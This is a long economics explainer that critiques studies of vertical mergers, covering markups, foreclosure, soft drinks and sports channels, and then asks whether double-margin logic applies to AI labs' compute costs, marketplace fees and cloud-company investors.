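The buyers' own markups didn't change significantly. For buyers in vertical takeovers, the estimate was −0.6% with a standard error of 2.8 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of about 6% to a rise of about 5%. Bellucci and Rungi pointed out that many buyers own dozens of companies, which makes the effect of adding another hard to detect in their accounts. This part of the paper also seems to contain a mistake, because it marks a 5.3% rise in buyers' market share as highly significant but gives it a standard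 error of 16.5 points.

### How firm is the 0.7%?

Bellucci and Rungi repeated the analysis in several ways, and the estimates for vertical takeovers vary a lot.

| Version of the analysis | Change in target's markup, % (standard error) | Vertical takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | −0.7 (0.3) | 1,955 |
| Strict definition of vertical (top quarter of industry links) | −1.3 (0.4) | 956 |
| Loose definition (all but the bottom quarter) | −0.4 (0.3) | 2,517 |
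| Labour as the flexible input | −0.1 (0.9) | 1,955 |
| Materials and labour combined | −0.2 (0.1) | 1,955 |
| Simpler estimate of the output elasticity | −0.5 (0.3) | 1,955 |
| Low-tech industries | 0.0 (0.5) | 576 |
| Medium-low-tech industries | −0.7 (0.3) | 567 |
| Medium-high-tech industries | −1.2 (0.5) | 669 |
| High-tech industries | −1.3 (1.5) | 143 |

The best support for the paper's explanation is that the effect is larger where the two industries trade more, as we would expect if takeovers lower markups by removing double margins. The 956 takeovers with the strongest links also seem to account for nearly all of the main result. If their average effect was −1.3%, the other 999 takeovers in the main group must have averaged only about −0.1%.

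The choice of input is a more serious problem. In theory, any input that a firm can freely adjust should give the same markup. The authors preferred materials because European firms find it hard to hire and fire quickly, which is reasonable, and the estimate based on labour is too imprecise to contradict theirs. But the estimate that combines materials and labour is precise and less than a third as large. Much of the 0.7% may therefore reflect a shift from labour to materials, with little change in the gap between price and total variable cost. The main results are consistent with this, since sales and variable costs rose by almost the same percentage.

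The method also assumes that, without a takeover, the targets' markups would have moved in parallel with those of the comparison firms. Researchers usually check this by looking for differences between the two groups before the takeover. Markups fail this check. If the two groups had been moving in parallel, differences this large would appear only about 1% of the time. The study attributes the failure to a single period and notes that the average difference before the takeover was not significant. That average was 0.7%, as large as the main result but in the opposite direction. Sales, market share and capital intensity all pass the same check, so those findings are more reliable.

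A simpler method, which pairs each target with one similar firm, gave a much larger fall of 3.8% after vertical takeovers. But it also gave a fall of 4.3% after horizontal ones, where there is usually no double margin to remove, so the removal of double margins can't be the only effect it picks up. The study relies mainly on its other method because the simpler one doesn't deal properly with takeovers that happen in different years.

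The study also reported falls of 1.1% in the 15 countries that joined the EU before 2004, 1.2% in the five largest economies and 1.4% when the buyer was foreign. It described all three as larger than the main result. However, these figures appear to be averages from a year-by-year analysis, and the same average for all vertical takeovers is a fall of 1.4%. The falls in the subgroups may therefore be no larger than the overall fall.

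The study included only 143 takeovers in high-tech manufacturing, too few to support any conclusion. The estimated change in markups was the same size as in strongly linked industries, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 4% to a rise of between 1% and 2%. Bellucci and Rungi suggested that markups in high-tech manufacturing may respond less to a change of owner because a few powerful firms dominate these industries, but the data can't confirm this.

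### A different answer in 2022

In an earlier version of the study, *Supply Chains, Takeovers, and Market Power*, Bellucci and Rungi (2022) reported a much larger effect, with vertical takeovers lowering markups by 2.75%. They used data on 362,125 subsidiaries and 3,243 vertical takeovers from 2011 to 2019, and treated labour as the flexible input. When they treated labour this way again in the later version, but with different data and a more flexible model of production, the effect almost disappeared.

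The two versions differ on more than the size of the effect. In the 2022 version, neither sales nor market share rose significantly after a vertical takeover, and return on investment fell by 4.4%. Targets had higher markups than other firms in the 2022 data and lower ones in the later data. In the 2022 version, markups fell in low-tech industries, and the authors explained that these industries had more room to cut margins. In the later version, markups fell in medium-tech industries, and the authors explained that low-tech industries had little room to cut margins. Neither result is good evidence that room to cut margins determines where markups fall, because the authors used that idea to explain opposite findings.

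The later version covers more years and more firms, so its 0.7% figure deserves more weight than the earlier 2.75%. Both versions found that vertical takeovers didn't significantly raise the target's markup. This is useful evidence against the idea that such takeovers routinely let the target charge much more over its costs, but weaker evidence that they make products cheaper.

### Who gets the benefit?

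A target's markup can fall without any change in what consumers pay, because a parent can choose the price at which its subsidiaries trade with each other, known as the transfer price. In the earlier example, the supplier's cost is 20 a unit. Suppose its customer already pays 20 a unit plus a fixed fee of 1,000. On sales of 40 units, the supplier earns 1,800 and spends 800, so its accounts show a markup of 2.25. If the customer then takes over the supplier and stops paying the fee, the supplier's revenue falls to 800 and its markup to 1. Consumers pay 60 a unit both before and after the takeover.

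The supplier's sales fall in this example, whereas the average target's sales rose. But if the parent also moved orders from independent suppliers to the target, the target could have a lower markup, higher sales and a larger market share, which is the pattern Bellucci and Rungi found. That pattern could be the first sign of customer foreclosure. Company accounts can't show whether the target sold more for this reason or because its products became cheaper, which would be benign.

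Transfer prices can distort the results for downstream targets as well. If a parent charges its new subsidiary more for materials, the subsidiary's materials share rises and its measured markup falls, even if its customers pay the same price. The method assumes that firms take the price of materials as given, which may not be true after a vertical takeover. A target might also close a workshop and buy the parts from an affiliate instead. This would raise its spending on materials and reduce its fixed assets, and capital intensity did fall by 7.2%.

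If the parent were simply keeping the margin the target lost, the parent's own markup should rise, but the estimates for buyers are too imprecise to show whether it did. Separate results for upstream and downstream targets would help, because downstream targets are more likely to sell to customers outside the group. Bellucci and Rungi argued that markups could fall for either kind of target, but they didn't estimate the two effects separately. They also wrote that more work was needed to learn whether consumers benefit and whether the firms could have made the same gains without merging.

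### The missing rivals and the missing deals

The study follows targets and buyers but not the firms that compete with them. A rival that lost its supplier would be among the hundreds of thousands of comparison firms but not identified as a rival. Having rivals in the comparison group could also distort the main estimate. If they raised their markups after a takeover, the target's markup would look lower by comparison even if it hadn't changed. The distortion is probably small, since few of the comparison firms would be close rivals of any target.

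Two studies identify merging firms' rivals using information about markets that Bellucci and Rungi didn't have. In *Mergers and market power*, Stiebale and Szücs took their lists of competitors from the European Commission's merger decisions and found that rivals raised their markups after mergers. In September 2026 the Commission published a newer study by the same economists that links merging firms and their rivals to Orbis accounts. Neither study is specifically about vertical mergers.

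The findings are also limited because the targets were small. A firm with 0.3% of its industry's sales usually can't harm competitors by refusing to supply them. Some targets may have dominated a niche, since a sector such as machinery contains hundreds of separate markets, but most were probably too small for foreclosure to be a realistic concern. The average markup across nearly 2,000 such takeovers could be low even if the few involving a hard-to-replace supplier caused serious harm.

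The data also exclude takeovers that an authority blocked or the companies abandoned. Bellucci and Rungi suggested that horizontal takeovers had no effect on markups because EU merger control stops the harmful ones. If they are right, the sample is missing some of the most informative deals. But most of the takeovers in the sample were probably too small for the Commission to examine, although national authorities may have reviewed some of them. The average target's sales were about 31 million, presumably in euros, and the Commission normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the firms each have EU sales of €100 million or more.

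The study also excludes investments that don't give the investor control. A manufacturer whose supplier bought 14.6% of its shares would count as not taken over and could be in the comparison group.

The most important gap, which the study acknowledges, is that its data and methods "do not allow us to identify indirect effects on the market structure", including foreclosure. The study adds that concerns about foreclosure "do not undermine the importance of considering direct efficiency gains". An authority should count a real saving even when it can't measure every possible harm. But this argument holds only if the lower markup is a saving, and in the earlier example of a buyer that dropped a cheaper supplier, the markup could fall while the price rose. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to know what outside customers paid and which suppliers lost business.

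## What does other research show about rivals after vertical mergers?

Rivals often lose when a supplier merges with one of its customers, but consumers don't always. Bellucci and Rungi could not identify rivals in their data, so this evidence comes from other economists. One pair followed supply relationships between large companies in many industries. Two other teams studied one American industry each, soft drinks and pay television, in enough detail to draw some conclusions about prices.

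### Broken supply links

Boehm and Sonntag (2020), in *Vertical Integration and Foreclosure*, tested whether a supplier's other customers stop buying from it after it merges with one of them. They matched FactSet Revere, a commercial database of large companies' suppliers, customers and competitors, to records of mergers between 2003 and 2016. They counted a merger as vertical only if the two firms were already trading with each other. This definition is stricter than Bellucci and Rungi's, which relied on links between industries, and only 201 full mergers met it.

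In an average year, about 22% of the supply relationships in the data ended. In 206 cases, a supplier merged with a customer that competed with another of its customers. The supplier's relationship with the other customer then ended in 105 of those cases, or 51%. The merging customer bought the supplier in all but one of the 206 cases.

A supplier might drop customers after any merger, so Boehm and Sonntag separated two effects:

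chance that a link breaks = α × (supplier merges with any customer) + β × (that customer competes with the buyer) + other factors.

Here the buyer is a customer outside the merger, and each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The other factors include anything that affected all of the buyer's supply links in a given year, so a buyer that was shrinking and dropping suppliers generally would not produce a false result. The estimate of α was about one percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate of β was 17.6 points, with a standard error of 6.2. Mergers with unrelated customers made little difference, but a merger with one of the buyer's competitors nearly doubled the usual risk that the link would break.

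### Did the mergers cause the breaks?

Reverse causation is possible. If a supplier plans to drop a product, a customer that depends on it might buy the supplier to keep the product available. The other customers would have lost the product even without the merger.

Boehm and Sonntag therefore looked for mergers prompted by something unrelated to the supplier's business. When investors pull money out of a mutual fund, the fund has to sell shares, which can lower the share price of a company that is doing well and make it more likely to attract a buyer. For each large American fund that lost more than 5% of its assets in a quarter, they calculated how many of the supplier's shares the fund would have sold if it had cut all its holdings by the same proportion. They then focused on mergers within two years after the heaviest selling pressure.

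Economists call an outside influence like this an instrument. Using it raised the estimate of β to between 22 and 28 points. This makes reverse causation less likely, but the instrument helps to explain only why the supplier was for sale, not why a competitor of the buyer acquired it rather than an unrelated customer. Boehm and Sonntag acknowledged that an instrument for that would be hard to find. They also repeated the analysis for suppliers whose sales had been growing, which are less likely to be abandoning products, and got estimates between 21 and 38 points.

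Something else, such as a new technology, might cause both the merger and the broken supply link. Deals that companies announced and then abandoned would be a good comparison, since those companies presumably faced similar changes, but the data contained very few. Boehm and Sonntag instead used rumoured mergers that never happened. After a rumour that a supplier would merge with a buyer's competitor, the estimated extra risk of a break was 0.4 points, with a standard error of 4.0. Even the top of the 95% confidence interval, about 8 points, is less than half the effect of an actual merger. Rumours are an imperfect comparison, though, because companies that were the subject of a baseless rumour may never have faced the conditions that lead to a merger.

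Even if the mergers caused the breaks, the merged firms may not have refused to supply anyone. In 2007 the hard drive maker Western Digital bought Komag, which made disks for its drives and for those of its rivals Seagate, Maxtor and Hitachi. A Western Digital executive told analysts that it would deliver the volumes Komag had promised, but that those rivals might order much less. The supply relationships ended. Boehm and Sonntag suggested that customers sometimes leave because they don't want a competitor to learn their plans. A promise to keep supplying them would not address that concern.

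### What a lost supplier costs

Losing a supplier matters little if an equally good one is available. Boehm and Sonntag found no clear fall in sales for the average buyer whose supplier merged with one of the buyer's competitors. But if the buyer had no other supplier in that supplier's industry, its sales were about 13% lower than those of a buyer whose supplier had merged with an unrelated company. Sales usually rose a little after a supplier merged with an unrelated company, so the fall was nearer 9% when compared with having no merging supplier. The fall was temporary, and the buyers didn't reduce their workforces.

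The 13% figure is imprecise, and the true difference could be anywhere from about 2% to 23%. The estimated difference was smaller for buyers with alternative suppliers, at about 10% for a buyer with one alternative and 6% for a buyer with five.

The buyer might also have lost sales because the merger made its competitor more efficient. If so, the competitor's other rivals should have lost sales too, including those that had never bought from the supplier. Boehm and Sonntag found no significant fall among them, and concluded that greater efficiency was unlikely to explain the broken links. But their estimate with controls was a fall of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.8 points, so a loss of up to about 10% is still possible, which is as large as the effect they were trying to explain.

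Their data also have no prices, so they couldn't tell whether consumers paid more. The database is incomplete too. It listed about 500 suppliers for Walmart in 2016, when the real number was probably in the tens of thousands. The missing links are mostly small, so the results apply to relationships important enough for a large company to mention in public.

### Cheaper Coke, dearer Dr Pepper

Retail prices are available for soft drinks. Coca-Cola and PepsiCo make concentrate and sell it to bottlers, which add carbonated water and sell the drinks to shops. Each bottler has an exclusive territory, and many also bottle drinks for Dr Pepper Snapple Group, a smaller concentrate maker. In 2009 and 2010, Coca-Cola and PepsiCo bought bottlers that handled about three quarters of their own American sales of bottled and canned drinks and 34% of Dr Pepper Snapple's. The two companies then bought new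 licences to keep selling Dr Pepper and its sister brands, so they did not refuse to deal with their rival.

Luco and Marshall (2020), in *The Competitive Impact of Vertical Integration by Multiproduct Firms*, compared shop prices across 443 counties from 2007 to 2012. They expected the prices of the two groups of drinks to move in opposite directions.

Suppose a bottler earns 20 cents on a bottle of either Coke or Dr Pepper, and the maker of each drink's concentrate earns another 30 cents. An independent bottler has no reason to favor either drink. If Coca-Cola buys the bottler, the merged firm earns 50 cents on a Coke but still only 20 on a Dr Pepper, so it gains 30 cents whenever a customer switches to Coke. This gives it a reason to cut the price of Coke and raise the price of Dr Pepper. Luco and Marshall named the incentive to raise Dr Pepper's price the Edgeworth-Salinger effect, after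 two economists who worked on the theory. The price rise comes from the same removal of a double margin that makes Coke cheaper to sell.

To measure the effect, they compared the same drink in counties with and without a merged bottler, using only places where other effects of the mergers were unlikely to interfere. Separately, they compared different drinks in the same shop. They also calculated price indices that gave more weight to popular drinks. The table shows percentage changes, with standard errors in parentheses.

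| Comparison | Coca-Cola drinks | PepsiCo drinks | Dr Pepper Snapple drinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same drink in different counties | −0.9 (0.6) | −0.8 (0.5) | +1.2 (0.3) |
| Different drinks in the same shop | −1.1 (0.3) | −1.2 (0.5) | +2.2 (0.3) from Coca-Cola's bottler; +0.7 (0.3) from PepsiCo's |
| Index weighted by sales | −0.6 (0.7) | −2.2 (0.6) | +4.8 (0.8) |

The price rises for Dr Pepper and its sister brands are more certain than the cuts. The rises appeared in every comparison and began soon after the mergers. The cuts in the first row could be due to chance, and they disappeared in a version that used all the counties. They also took about seven quarters to appear, so Luco and Marshall warned that something other than the removal of double margins might have caused them.

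The price index for all soft drinks fell by 0.1%, with a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. Coca-Cola and PepsiCo sell far more than Dr Pepper Snapple, so small price cuts on their drinks can offset larger increases on its brands. The average shopper probably paid about the same as before, while people loyal to Dr Pepper paid more. Luco and Marshall estimated that the mergers also reduced revenue from Dr Pepper Snapple's drinks by 1.3%, while raising revenue from Coca-Cola's by 1.7% and PepsiCo's by 2.2%.

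The sizes of these price changes depend on the method. An earlier draft of the paper, *Vertical Integration with Multiproduct Firms* (2017), reported that prices fell 1.4% for the drinks without double margins and rose 3.9% for the others, and concluded that prices had increased on average. The published version still finds a fall for the first group and a rise for the second, but it no longer finds an overall increase.

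Coca-Cola and PepsiCo's choice of which bottlers to buy may explain some of the difference, but probably not much. Prices in the two groups of counties had moved in parallel before the mergers, and comparisons limited to neighbouring counties gave similar results.

### Sports channels and satellite television

In American pay television, the same merger can lead to both foreclosure and lower prices. Regional sports networks are channels that show local teams. Some belong to cable companies, which compete for subscribers with the satellite companies DirecTV and Dish. Cable and satellite companies pay each network they carry a monthly fee per subscriber. A cable company that owns a network can avoid a double margin on its own subscriptions, but it may also gain by charging satellite companies more for the network or refusing to supply it to them.

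Crawford, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *The Welfare Effects of Vertical Integration in Multichannel Television Markets*, built a mathematical model of the industry using data from 2000 to 2010. They estimated how much households valued each channel from viewing figures, the fees distributors paid, and how market shares varied with the channels on offer. If a cable company carried its own sports channel more widely than the channel's value to it as a distributor would justify, they took this as a sign that the company was considering the channel's profits. They took lower availability of the channel to competing distributors as a sign of foreclosure.

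They estimated that when a merged distributor set its prices, it counted only 79 cents of each dollar its channel earned. Common ownership therefore removed much of the double margin but not all of it. The same companies gave full weight to the gains from denying a channel to a rival. Textbook models assume that a merged firm acts as one, but these companies apparently did so more reliably when they could hurt a competitor than in pricing, where it would have saved their customers money.

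The team then simulated what would happen if a distributor owned each of 26 sports channels, one at a time. U.S. program access rules required many such owners to supply their rivals, so the team ran the simulation with and without effective rules. The table shows average changes compared with separate ownership.

| Outcome | Merger with access rules | Merger without access rules |
|---|---|---|
| Cable prices | −1.2% | −1.1% |
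| Cable systems' carriage of the channel | +9.4% | +8.6% |
| Fees paid by rivals that still get the channel | −0.7% | +17.1% |
| Satellite companies' profits | −2.2% | −3.2% |
| Consumer welfare | +1.5% | +1.3% |
| Channels withheld from rivals | None | 4 of 26 |

Even without access rules, consumers gained about 39 cents per household per month on average, mostly because cable became cheaper. Consumer welfare rose by 1.4% in the 22 markets where rivals could still buy the channel, but by a statistically insignificant 0.4% in the four where they couldn't. In two of those four, Philadelphia and San Diego, the point estimates were losses for consumers.

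Satellite companies lost some business even when the rules guaranteed them access, because cable became a better deal. A fall in a rival's profits is therefore not enough to show foreclosure. Cable prices were also 0.1% higher without the rules. This fits the stakeholder effect, since the merged firm earned more from each satellite subscriber after raising the fee.

The balance depends on how much weight a channel's owner gives to the gains from hurting rivals. A weight of 1 means the owner treats a dollar gained this way like any other dollar. Crawford and colleagues could estimate only a minimum weight, 1.4, which they used for the results above. At a weight of 2, the average consumer gain without access rules shrinks to 0.4%, and at 3 it becomes a loss of 0.2%.

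The simulation also keeps each company's investment fixed. If satellite companies responded to lower profits by spending less on their service, cable would face weaker competition later and some of the price cut might not last. But mergers could also encourage useful investment, such as in better programmes, so changes in investment could make the outcome better or worse than the simulation predicts. The model also doesn't allow for a cable company dropping a competing sports channel to weaken it.

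### What decides whether consumers gain?

Economists who have surveyed this research disagree about what it shows. Francine Lafontaine and Margaret Slade took a favourable view of vertical integration in 2007. Two reviews published in 2021, one by Marissa Beck and Fiona Scott Morton and another by Slade, were more critical. They disagree partly because most studies cover one industry, and the industries differ. Boehm and Sonntag listed earlier work that found foreclosure in cable television, petrol retailing and video games, and other work that found none in concrete or beer. Luco and Marshall describe the concrete study, published by Ali Hortaçsu and Chad Syverson in 2007, as finding that prices fell when cement makers and concrete firms integrated, so any savings outweighed any foreclosure.

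Economists tend to study industries with good data or a known dispute, so counting the studies on each side wouldn't settle much. Looking for what distinguishes the industries with good outcomes from those with bad ones is more useful.

A merger can remove a double margin only if the two firms trade with each other, and many commonly owned firms don't. In *Vertical Integration and Input Flows*, Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson (2014) found that about half of upstream establishments, such as factories, shipped nothing to downstream establishments in the same company. They proposed that companies own several stages of production mainly to share intangible inputs, which don't appear in shipments. Sharing these inputs would be a benefit, but a different one from the price cut in Spengler's model. The finding also makes Bellucci and Rungi's explanation harder to accept without evidence that the firms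 traded with each other.

In Boehm and Sonntag's data, when a supplier merged with a buyer's competitor, the merger was more likely to break the supply link if the supplier had few competitors, which left the buyer with fewer alternatives. Their estimates imply that the merger raised the risk of a break by about 38 percentage points if the supplier had three competitors and 18 points if it had 20. This pattern fits foreclosure, but it became too imprecise to rely on when they also accounted for how many competitors the buyer had.

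A merged firm also has more reason to foreclose a rival when it can win most of the customers the rival loses. All four channels that Crawford and colleagues expected owners to withhold belonged to cable companies that could serve more than 85% of the households in the channel's area. A cable company with a smaller network would win a smaller share of the customers its rival loses, which means a lower diversion ratio.

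Research on soft drinks shows that prices can rise after a vertical merger even when nobody loses access. This can happen when the merged firm sells a competitor's product alongside its own and sets both prices. According to *Effects of vertical mergers on competition*, a Microeconomic Insights summary of the research, the merged firm has less incentive to raise the competitor's price when the two products are very close substitutes, because a small cut in the price of its own product is enough to win customers over. If customers use the products together, the merger pushes both prices down.

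The same merger can also have different effects under different rules. In the television simulations, cable prices fell slightly more with effective access rules than without them, and the rules prevented both the higher fees and the withheld channels. But the team assumed that the rules worked perfectly. In practice, a regulator would have to know what a fair fee was to stop an owner from charging more.

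## Does the logic of a car maker's supply chain carry over to AI?

The simplest example of a vertical merger, a car maker buying the company that makes its steering wheels, resembles AI even less than soft drinks and sports channels do. It is only an illustration, since Bellucci and Rungi studied manufacturing in general, but it shows what has to be true for a takeover to lower prices. Some of those conditions hold in AI, but several important ones don't.

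### A steering wheel for every car

Each car needs one steering wheel, and the car maker pays for each wheel, so the supplier's margin is part of the cost of every extra car. If a takeover removes that margin, the car maker has a reason to cut its price and sell more cars, and both factories can raise their output. The supplier doesn't sell cars, so the car maker isn't buying a competitor. Spengler's example applies directly under these conditions.

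Real car production fits some of this logic. Hahn (2024), in *Who Is in the Driver's Seat*, studied European car makers and their suppliers from 2002 to 2018, assuming that a factory can replace workers with machines but can't make the same model with fewer parts. The car makers' total margins stayed at around 10% to 15%. These margins combine the markup on cars with the markdown on parts (the gap between what a part is worth to the car maker and what it pays). The split between markup and markdown varied a lot, so a steady total margin can hide large changes in how much of it comes from car buyers and how much from suppliers.

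Car makers' purchases of parts fit the textbook model less closely. Suppliers first compete to design a part, and the winner then negotiates a contract that usually lasts as long as the car model, typically six to eight years. In Hahn's model, the car maker decides how many cars to build before it negotiates, so the negotiation only divides a fixed profit, and a cheaper steering wheel doesn't lead to more cars. A takeover would lower the price of cars only if the merged firm used a lower cost for parts when it planned its output. The model assumes that the car maker sets output first, but this is plausible for contracts this long.

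Car makers once made many of their own parts and began selling off those businesses in the 1970s. They presumably wouldn't have done so if owning a supplier were always profitable. So even in cars, an authority can't take the double margin for granted.

### The one-off cost of training

*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. The research group Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and about $2.7 billion on running its models in 2025.

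Training a model costs the same whether it later answers a thousand questions or a trillion. If the downstream firm in Spengler's example also had to pay a fixed cost of 500, its profit would be (P − w)(100 − P) − 500, which is largest at the same price as before. Cheaper training compute would leave a lab with more money but no new reason to charge less for each answer.

A margin on training compute does harm in another way, by making labs train less. Suppose the xth unit of training compute is worth 100 − x to a lab and costs a cloud company 20 to supply. A separate cloud company would charge 60, and the lab would buy 40 units. A merged company would consider only the cost of 20, so it would use 80 units. Customers would get a better model, though not a cheaper one. They might gain less than the lab, because part of training's value to a lab comes from winning customers from other labs.

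In the long run, a lab has to recover its training costs. If it can't, it will have to find new investors or leave the market, and prices may rise once there are fewer labs. So training costs eventually affect prices, but not through the mechanism in the car example.

### The meter and the marketplace

Running models is closer to making cars. Sacra's company profile *Anthropic* reports that 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage-based charges. Customers pay by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. More usage requires more compute, so a cloud company that charges more for compute than it costs to supply can create a double margin.

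However, the amount of compute per answer varies. As PitchBook (2026) explained, a model processes a prompt in one pass but generates its answer one token at a time, and the chip must read the whole model from memory for each new token. Anthropic therefore charges five times as much for output as for input with its Opus models. A chip can also handle many customers' requests each time it reads the model, so each answer costs less when the chip is busy.

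The possible saving is limited. Compute for serving customers cost Anthropic less than a fifth of its revenue in the first half of 2026. If a third of that spending was the suppliers' margin, which is only a guess, removing the whole margin would save about 6 cents per dollar of sales. That would still be large compared with the 0.7% fall in markups in the European study. But a takeover by one cloud company would remove only that company's margin.

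Contracts may already have removed some of the double margin. Until Anthropic's spending reaches the minimum it owes Amazon or Google, using a little more compute adds nothing to its bill. A fixed fee can remove a double margin without a merger in much the same way.

But Anthropic has also been buying short-term compute. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quoted Anthropic's explanation that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. It made up about half of the $9.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. If a lab in this position served one fewer customer, it could rent less short-term compute. One more answer therefore costs the lab the short-term price, even if the chip that produces it is covered by a cheaper long-term contract.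 A takeover by Amazon would lower this cost only if Amazon sold Anthropic the short-term compute or had spare capacity to replace it.

Marketplace fees add another margin, but a percentage fee raises prices less than its size suggests. Suppose a lab sets its own final price, P, pays 20 for each unit and gives the marketplace 16 cents of each dollar, roughly the reported share for 2025. Its profit is (0.84P − 20)(100 − P), and it charges about 61.9, compared with 60 without the fee. At 35 cents on the dollar, it would charge about 65.4. If its cost were 60 a unit, the 16-cent fee would raise its price from 80 to 85.7. The fee raises the price less when an answer costs little to produce compared with its price, as seems to be true of Anthropic. It can move a lot of money from the lab to the cloud company without changing what customers pay much.

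### When there is no more compute to sell

The merged firm in Spengler's example cuts its price from 80 to 60 because it can double its output from 20 units to 40. If the supplier can make only 20 units, a price of 60 would leave half of the demand for 40 units unmet. The merged firm can sell all 20 units at 80, so it charges 80, as the separate firms did.

| Capacity (units) | Price with separate firms | Price with one joint firm |
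|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 90 |
| 20 | 80 | 80 |
| 30 | 80 | 70 |
| 40 or more | 80 | 60 |

A merger can still lower prices later by making new capacity worth more to its owner. With 20 units in use, another unit would add about 60 to the joint firm's revenue and cost 20 to make, for a gain of 40. A separate supplier would gain nothing, because it would have to lower its price on every unit to sell the extra one. If each unit of new capacity cost 20, the joint firm would add 10 units and charge 70, while the separate supplier would add none.

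That benefit comes only once the new data centres and chips are available. It also may not require a merger, because a lab that promises to buy a large amount of compute, as Anthropic has, gives the supplier a similar reason to build.

How closely this example fits AI depends on how scarce compute is. The high price of short-term compute suggests a shortage, although buyers pay extra for short notice in many markets. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that Anthropic told investors the market for compute is "intensely competitive". On the other hand, Epoch AI estimated that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so a lab willing to pay enough can take capacity from other users. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* also estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold each year, which would be hard if there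 were no more compute to buy.

Anthropic's prices don't fit a strict capacity limit either, because a company with fixed capacity and fast-growing demand would normally raise its prices. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced the company's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or about 3.5% of third-quarter revenue.

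Competition may have forced the cuts, but labs can also get more work out of the same chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could apparently do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. AI probably falls between the second and third rows of the table, because output can grow, but not as quickly or cheaply as a merged firm would like.

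### Which number is the markup?

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about 1.8 times its total compute spending, at least five times its compute spending on serving customers, and 0.96 times its total operating expenses. Someone could present any of these ratios as a rough markup. The ratio of at least five is closest to the economic definition because it excludes research, but it also excludes marketplace fees and other costs that rise with sales. Sacra calculated a ratio of 1.72 between revenue and all compute spending for the third quarter, and warned that this "does not establish a gross margin".

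OpenAI's accounts raise the same problem. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI probably earned a decent gross margin from running its models, but that marketing and staff costs brought its operating margin close to zero, even before research costs. Treating research as a variable cost would give a much lower markup than treating it as a fixed cost.

A low markup can also be a temporary choice. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) compared AI companies to early Amazon, which used low prices to build a customer base, and predicted that today's subsidies would end. Low markups aren't unusual. *The Micro-Aggregated Profit Share* (2023) estimated markups from a database of American company accounts and found that the bottom quarter of companies had markups below one. If a lab's markup fell after a cloud company bought it, the takeover might have removed a double margin, or the new owner might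 be subsidizing prices to win customers from other labs and might raise them later.

A lab's costs are harder to measure when its investor is also its supplier. Suppose a cloud company pays 120 for shares worth 100 and then charges the lab 120 for compute worth 100. Neither company has gained anything, but the lab's compute appears to cost 20% more, and its markup appears lower. Cloud credits, which an investor can give a lab in place of cash, cause a similar problem. The lab's markup looks too high if it leaves the credits out of its costs, and too low if it counts them at list prices that no large customer pays.

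Revenue has a similar problem. Anthropic records marketplace sales before deducting the cloud company's share, and Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* pointed out that this makes its revenue look larger than that of companies that deduct the share first. If a sale is $100, the cloud company's share is $16 and compute costs $40, the ratio of revenue to compute is 2.5 under the first method and 2.1 under the second, although everyone pays and receives the same amounts.

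Amazon, Google and Microsoft also use Claude themselves, so some of Anthropic's revenue comes from the companies that supply its compute. *Multilateral Market Power in Input-Output Networks* (2026) shows that comparing the markups of a supplier and its customer is straightforward only if their goods divide neatly into upstream and downstream and no other companies connect the two. Amazon and Anthropic don't meet that condition, because Amazon is Anthropic's supplier, reseller and competitor at once.

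Finally, the European study estimated how output responds to inputs by comparing thousands of manufacturers. There are only a handful of frontier labs, and it isn't obvious how to measure their output. Hahn had a milder version of this measurement problem, because a factory that makes SUVs needs different inputs from one that makes Minis, and dealt with it by including the cars' prices and characteristics in the estimates. A million output tokens cost $10 from Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 and $50 from its Fable 5.1, so treating all tokens as identical would give the wrong answer. New models also arrive too quickly to provide a long series of comparable prices.

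### Better models or cheaper ones?

Labs compete mainly by releasing better models and releasing them sooner. Sacra reports that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them when a new release changes which model is better at a task. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic's growth had slowed in the third quarter largely because its models had become weaker relative to its rivals', though seasonal demand may also have contributed.

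Price matters too, especially to businesses that use a lot of AI. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), the head of one technology company called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". But a cheaper model still has to be good enough, and one that needs three attempts at a task may not save money.

Markups can be misleading when quality changes. Suppose a lab improves its model without raising the cost of running it, and demand rises from 100 − P to 120 − P. With a cost of 20, the lab raises its price from 60 to 70, and its markup rises from 3 to 3.5. Consumer surplus also rises, from 800 to 1,250, because the improvement is worth more to customers than the extra they pay.

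The reverse can also happen. If a takeover made a lab slower to improve its models, demand could fall, along with the lab's price and markup. In a study like Bellucci and Rungi's, this might look like the benefit of removing a double margin, even though customers had lost a better product.

### Software made for one chip

A steering wheel is usually made for one model of car, so the car maker and supplier depend on each other. Hahn cites a survey of the German industry that found car makers rarely used two suppliers for the same part and never kept a backup. This dependence can make disputes expensive. A price dispute with one supplier, Prevent, cost Volkswagen an estimated €100 million.

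A GPU isn't made for one customer in this way. If a lab stops renting it, the cloud company can rent it to another lab. A lab depends on a particular kind of chip mostly because of the lab's own software. To run a model cheaply, engineers adapt its code to the chip's memory, its connections to other chips and the chip maker's software. Moving the model to a different kind of chip means redoing some of this work and testing that the model still behaves properly.

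Anthropic has invested in software that spreads its work across four makes of chip, so that it depends less on any one supplier. Forlini reported that this software took "years of significant investment". A lab that had always used one kind of chip would find it much harder to switch suppliers.

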